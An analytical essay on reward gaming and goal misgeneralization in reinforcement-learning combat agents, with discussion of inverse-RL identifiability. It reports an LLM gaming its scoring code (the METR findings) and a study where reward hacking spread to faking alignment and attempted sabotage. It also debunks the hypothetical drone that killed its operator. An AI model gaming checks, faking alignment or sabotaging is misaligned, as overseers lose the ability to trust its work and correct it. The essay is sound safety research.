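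| Red always moved south | Cannon and Goericke | Suspected coding mistake | Observation of battles | No time to retrain |
| Blue left Fort Irwin to attack | *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* | Reward omitted the base | Review of the agent's strategy | Nothing reported |
| Aircraft lost quickly from a neutral start | Zhu and colleagues | Negative reward at every step | Low win rate | Gradual removal of the dense term |
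| Aircraft flew into the altitude floor | Lockheed Martin | Reward lacked an altitude term | Crashes in simulated fights | Added an altitude penalty |
| Aircraft broke off inside 800 feet | Lockheed Martin | Reward, perhaps added health | Review of the lost final | Nothing reported |
| Aircraft attacked head-on and nearly collided | Heron Systems | Simulator rules and selection by wins | Observation of fights | Planned to use cheap drones first |

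The researchers changed the reward in only three of these cases, and one of those changes, to the city values, was a planned experiment rather than a repair. A low win rate would have drawn attention to the quick losses and the crashes, but not to the armor on impassable terrain or the near collisions, which probably helped the agents win.

### The drone that "killed its operator"

The table omits the best-known story about a military agent gaming its reward because the events never happened. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air defenses (The Irish Times, 2023). In his account, when the drone's human operator told it not to attack a target, it killed the operator for keeping it from earning the points.

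Hamilton soon withdrew the account. According to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, the society added a notice on June 2 that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. Hamilton also said the Air Force had never run such an experiment. PolitiFact also concluded that there was no such simulation.

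The story describes a possible reward fault. If a kill earns points and disobeying an order loses none, an agent could gain by killing the operator who gives the orders. But an agent could learn this only in a simulator where the operator was a possible target and killing the operator stopped the orders, and only if it tried the attack during training. Nobody built or trained this drone, so there is no reward function or replay to examine, and the story is not evidence of how often agents behave this way.

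In June 2025, the evaluator METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 language model gamed the scoring in 0.7 percent of its runs on one set of mostly software tasks, and in about 30 percent on a set of AI research tasks. METR thought a likely reason for the gap was that the model could see the scoring code in the research tasks. The combat agents had no such access and could find a loophole only by chance during training.

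## What the behavior shows about what the agents valued

Atlatl's agents went straight to a city worth 60 points per turn, which could have several explanations. They may have acquired something like a preference for holding cities, which would lead them to the city on any map. They may instead have learned to head southwest, where this city was, or memorized a series of moves that earned points in training. All three would produce the same battle on the training map. On a new map, an instructor might see an opponent that takes the city, one that occupies an empty field, or one that wanders. It is similarly unclear what a fighter agent that attacks head-on has learned.

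### Preference, habit or the wrong goal

On one view, an agent's choices reveal what it values. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace this idea in control theory to 1964, when Kalman asked whether an observer could recover a controller's cost function by watching it act. Economists began using the idea in the 1970s to infer what people value from their decisions. By this reasoning, an agent that gives up 100 points for destroying Red to gain three more turns in the city values those turns more than the kill. This approach requires no theory of the network's inner workings, and it leads to predictions that testers can check. But a memorized routine also looks like a preference unless testers change the battle.

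In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward shapes an agent's policy but usually doesn't become the agent's goal. When the agent receives a reward, the learning algorithm makes the actions that led to it more likely in similar situations, whether or not the agent represents the reward at all. If a trainer rewards a robot for putting trash in a can, training strengthens whatever made the robot recognize trash and pick it up.

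Turner argues that selecting agents that earn high rewards need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal is the only red object in sight, for example, training also favors agents that go to red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people care more about other things.

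Turner uses the term "reward optimizer" only for an agent that would reliably choose to get reward without doing the task rather than do the task without reward. The combat agents never faced such a choice, because the reward counter was not part of the simulated battle and no order could change it directly. City farming is therefore not evidence of reward-seeking in this sense, since the agents earned their points by doing what the formula rewarded.

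The argument covers methods that adjust a policy directly, such as PPO, which Cannon and Goericke used. Under certain conditions, some other methods provably reach the best policy for the agent's reward. Turner considers these proofs irrelevant to real-world agents, which cannot try every action in every situation. A wargame with three units on a small map comes closer to meeting those conditions, so the reward function may predict behavior better there than in a larger system.

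Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can also skillfully pursue a goal that only coincided with the reward in training. Their main experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

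The reward function was correct, so checking how it weighted different outcomes would not have revealed the problem. A success rate can also obscure it by suggesting partial success. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. This small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at staying alive. When it missed the coin, it continued to the right, past the coin.

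More varied training helped. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when they placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels. In a follow-up study, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

The CoinRun agent also shows that "what the agent valued" may have more than one answer. PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates the return still to come. The critic's estimate was highest at the end wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to that estimate. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall, the actor kept going all 114 times, leaving the place where the critic's estimate was highest. Researchers could examine the critics of Atlatl's agents in the same way, by comparing their estimates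 when the city is present and when it is absent.

In another of their games, agents earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents treated keys as something like a goal in themselves, going out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

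Designers can also confuse means with ends when they write the reward. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue that reward functions often mix what people ultimately want with their beliefs about how to get it. The defense studies gave points for kills, river crossings and positions behind an enemy aircraft, which are mostly means. An agent could therefore learn exactly what its reward favored and still not value the purpose of the battle.

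### Why one policy fits many rewards

The designer of a combat agent knows which reward formula trained it, but not which formula describes its choices outside training, because many formulas fit the choices it made in training. Going straight to the city is the best plan at 60 points per turn, but also at 34 or 600. It is also the best plan if the reward gives points for standing on the city's hexagon, even when the city is gone. It is optimal even if the reward is zero everywhere, since every policy then earns the same.

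A small invented battle shows how to narrow the possibilities. Blue can take a city now for C points or destroy Red two steps later for R points, and the battle ends either way. Taking the city is better when

C > γ²R, or R / C < 1 / γ²

If an agent trained with γ = 0.9 takes the city, the kill could be worth anything up to 1.23 times as much as the city. If another agent trained on the same reward with γ = 0.99 destroys Red, the kill must be worth more than 1.02 times as much as the city. Together, the two choices place the ratio of kill value to city value between 1.02 and 1.23, although either choice alone leaves a wide range.

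Cao and colleagues prove a more general result for agents that choose partly at random and take better actions more often. The frequency of each action shows how much better it is than the others once all its consequences count. It doesn't show how much of that advantage comes immediately and how much comes later. If π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, the same policy is optimal for every reward of the form

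f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

Here λ is a constant that controls how random the choices are, and v can be any function of the state. In a battle with 100 states and 7 actions in each, it takes 700 numbers to describe the reward. The policy provides only 600 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so 100 remain free. The terms containing v have the form of a potential-based bonus, with v equal to −Φ. Such a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, so we can't tell from that policy whether the reward included one.

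More observation of the same kind may not show what an agent valued. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, found that several rewards can fit equally well even with unlimited data. This often does no harm. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that someone who only wants the best policy can use any reward that has the same best policies as the true one. Any such reward would therefore serve an instructor who needs an opponent for one fixed exercise, but not necessarily one who wants to predict what the opponent will do in a different exercise.

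Cao and colleagues show that observers can recover the reward, apart from a constant, if they know the optimal policies under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. Boron's agents illustrate why one setting is not enough. With the same reward, they massed their forces at discount factors above 0.98 and split them at lower ones. An observer who saw only the split attack might infer that the reward put a low value on Blue's losses.

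### The attack that worked only in odd columns

Cannon and Goericke's shifted-position test provides the most direct evidence on whether a combat agent learned a general aim. All five agents repeated their trained attack from the six starting positions in odd columns but moved at random from the eight in even columns.

The agents moved randomly from the even columns, which fits neither a general aim of destroying Red nor a wrong goal, such as reaching the center of the map. Agents with the general aim should at least have approached Red, and agents with a wrong goal should still have done something purposeful.

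Langosco and colleagues call this a failure of capability rather than pursuit of a wrong goal. To tell the two apart on a small grid, they calculated the probability that a recorded path came from an agent heading for some square rather than from a fixed rule with no destination. The probability was 0.9999 for an agent that reliably went to the wrong square and about 0.07 for one that had memorized a route and moved at random elsewhere. The calculation soon becomes impractical on larger maps, but the even-column battles clearly resemble the memorized route.

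The six successes are also weak evidence that the agent had an aim, because the network's design nearly guaranteed them. Cannon and Goericke had added a layer that kept only each filter's strongest response anywhere on the map, which discards most information about location. The first layer scans the map two cells at a time, so moving the formation by two columns gives the filters the same pattern, and the network should give the same orders, apart from effects at the map's edge. It would therefore have repeated any routine, good or bad, in the odd columns.

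Cannon and Goericke blame the way their program represents columns and suggest using software built for hexagonal maps. With that software, an agent might attack correctly from all 14 places, but this would still show only that it recognized a familiar formation. A test for a general aim would also have to change the distances between the units.

Their experiment with five city locations comes closer. Attacking first earned identical rewards on Maps 2 and 5, so an agent with a settled trade-off between kills and cities should have made the same choice on both. But four of the five agents skipped the fight on Map 5, even though they could carry out the attack and did so on Map 2 from the same starting positions. Their choice therefore seems to depend on which map they recognized rather than on a general trade-off between cities and kills.

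### Managers trained to kill, capture or defend

If rewards give agents lasting aims, agents trained on different rewards should behave differently in the same battles. *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, Black's 2024 dissertation, provides a large comparison of this kind in Atlatl. Black wanted a set of specialists so that another program could pick whichever had the highest predicted score at each moment.

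The comparison involves managers, which are programs that command groups of units. A manager chooses one of nine areas on a 10-by-10 map and sends its units there. During training, the units followed a handwritten script that attacked any enemy in range and sought out nearby cities and enemies once inside the area. The manager's reward could therefore influence where the units fought but not how they fought.

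Black trained managers on seven rewards and tested each in 10,000 battles. The table compares their average game scores with those of handwritten managers designed for roughly similar aims.

| Reward | What it favored | Learned manager | Handwritten manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupy city | Taking and holding cities | 53.0 | 195.2 |
| Seize Red city | Taking cities from Red | 23.1 | −52.2 |
| Boron's reward | Kills and cities, balanced against Blue's losses | 0.4 | None |
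| Defeat and capture | Destroying all of Red and taking every city | −30.4 | 167.5 |
| Defensive | Keeping Blue's units alive | −52.1 | −50.7 |
| Kamikaze | Damaging Red regardless of Blue's losses | −63.0 | −54.1 |
| Kill | Destroying Red | −86.2 | −54.1 |

The managers' ranking partly matches their labels. The two rewarded mainly for cities ranked above the two rewarded mainly for attacking. But the game score strongly favors cities. On a map with one city, a side earns 24 points for each phase it controls the city, up to 960 over 40 phases, while destroying a full-strength unit earns 100. A manager that often sent its units to cities for any reason would have scored well.

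Other results fit the labels less well. The defeat-and-capture reward gave extra weight to both things the game score counts, but the manager trained on it scored 83 points less than the manager rewarded for cities. The kamikaze manager, whose reward did not count Blue's losses, outscored the kill manager by 23 points. The city manager scored 142 points less than the handwritten program that went to cities by rule, so it had either learned a weaker version of that aim or pursued it less skillfully.

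Each average has a standard error of about 6 points, so the larger gaps are too big to be caused by luck in the test battles. They could still come from luck in training, because Black's results show only one manager for each reward. Training several for each would show whether kamikaze managers usually beat kill managers.

An earlier comparison in the same dissertation shows that an agent's score can be a poor guide to what it valued. Black trained agents that controlled individual units, including one rewarded for inflicting damage and one for occupying cities and staying grouped around them. In battles of 10 phases, the city agent came last of four with −103.3, while the damage agent scored −18.2. Black then retrained agents on the same kinds of reward, with different inputs and more training, and tested them in battles of up to 25 phases. This time the city agent did better, scoring 28.0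 to the damage agent's −232.7.

The longer battles probably explain part of the reversal, because they raised the maximum score for holding a single city from 240 to 600 points. An agent that sought cities equally often in both tests could have looked like a failure in one and a success in the other. A tester would need to count the enemy units each agent destroyed and the phases it held each city to find out whether its behavior followed the reward.

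### What would count as a stable value

A trained agent has a stable value, in a testable sense, if it makes the same trade-off on new maps, against new opponents, and when it has to give up more or less for each choice. This could also be called a habit, but it would predict the agent's behavior as well as a preference does.

Atlatl's agents received the positions and strengths of the units and sometimes the terrain, but not the number of points a city was worth, so they cannot respond if a tester changes that number after training. Retraining with a new value shows what the reward produces on average, but not what any one agent would do when circumstances change.

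The tester can instead keep the same agent and vary how many turns in the city it loses by fighting. When a city earns 24 points per turn and destroying Red earns 100, an agent that loses no units should fight if it gives up at most four turns in the city, and skip the fight if it gives up five. Testing on maps with the city at many distances would show where each agent switches from fighting to skipping the fight. If an agent switches at about the same point on maps it has never seen, with the city in any direction, it has probably learned a general trade-off. The tester could then replace the stationary Red unit with one that moves.

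The studies have tried parts of this:

| Study | What changed | Same trained agent? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannon and Goericke | Position of the formation | Yes | Attack worked in 6 of 14 places |
| Cannon and Goericke | Location of the city | Yes, on maps used in training | Four of five agents treated equal trade-offs differently |
| Cannon and Goericke | Value of the city | No | Most agents followed the break-even value |
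| Ballard | Opponent's behavior | Yes | No clear effect, but Red may never have learned to win |
| Källström and Heintz | Weight on speed or safety | Yes | Flight times changed as intended |
| Black | Reward | No | City rewards led to higher scores than kill rewards |

Källström and Heintz have the best evidence that agents can change how they trade one goal against another when the reward weights change. An instructor could change a weight after training, and the same agents flew differently. However, the agents were trained to respond to such changes, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary agent would adapt to a weight it had not encountered in training. None of these studies varied the map, the opponent and the weight together for one trained agent.

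Some systems may not have had a single value. Lockheed Martin's dogfight agent chose up to ten times per second among three policies with different rewards, so one flight could mix several trade-offs.

### Does reward gaming spread?

If gaming a reward made an agent more likely to cheat in general, an artifact found on one map would be a warning about everything else the agent does. Researchers have seen something like this in large language models. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat. It also began to fake good behavior, cooperate with malicious people and attempt sabotage, although the training had not rewarded any of this. When the training instructions presented cheating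 as acceptable, the model still cheated but did not develop the wider misconduct.

The effect of the instructions suggests that the spread depended on the associations with cheating that the model had learned from human writing before reinforcement learning began. Turner had cautioned in 2022 that the essay did not analyze how such earlier training changes the result. Atlatl's agents were not trained on text. They received grids of numbers, and each unit could only hold, move or fire, so they could not have learned to lie to an instructor. If city farming spreads in agents like these, it will appear as skipped fights on other maps, and a tester can look for it by moving the city.
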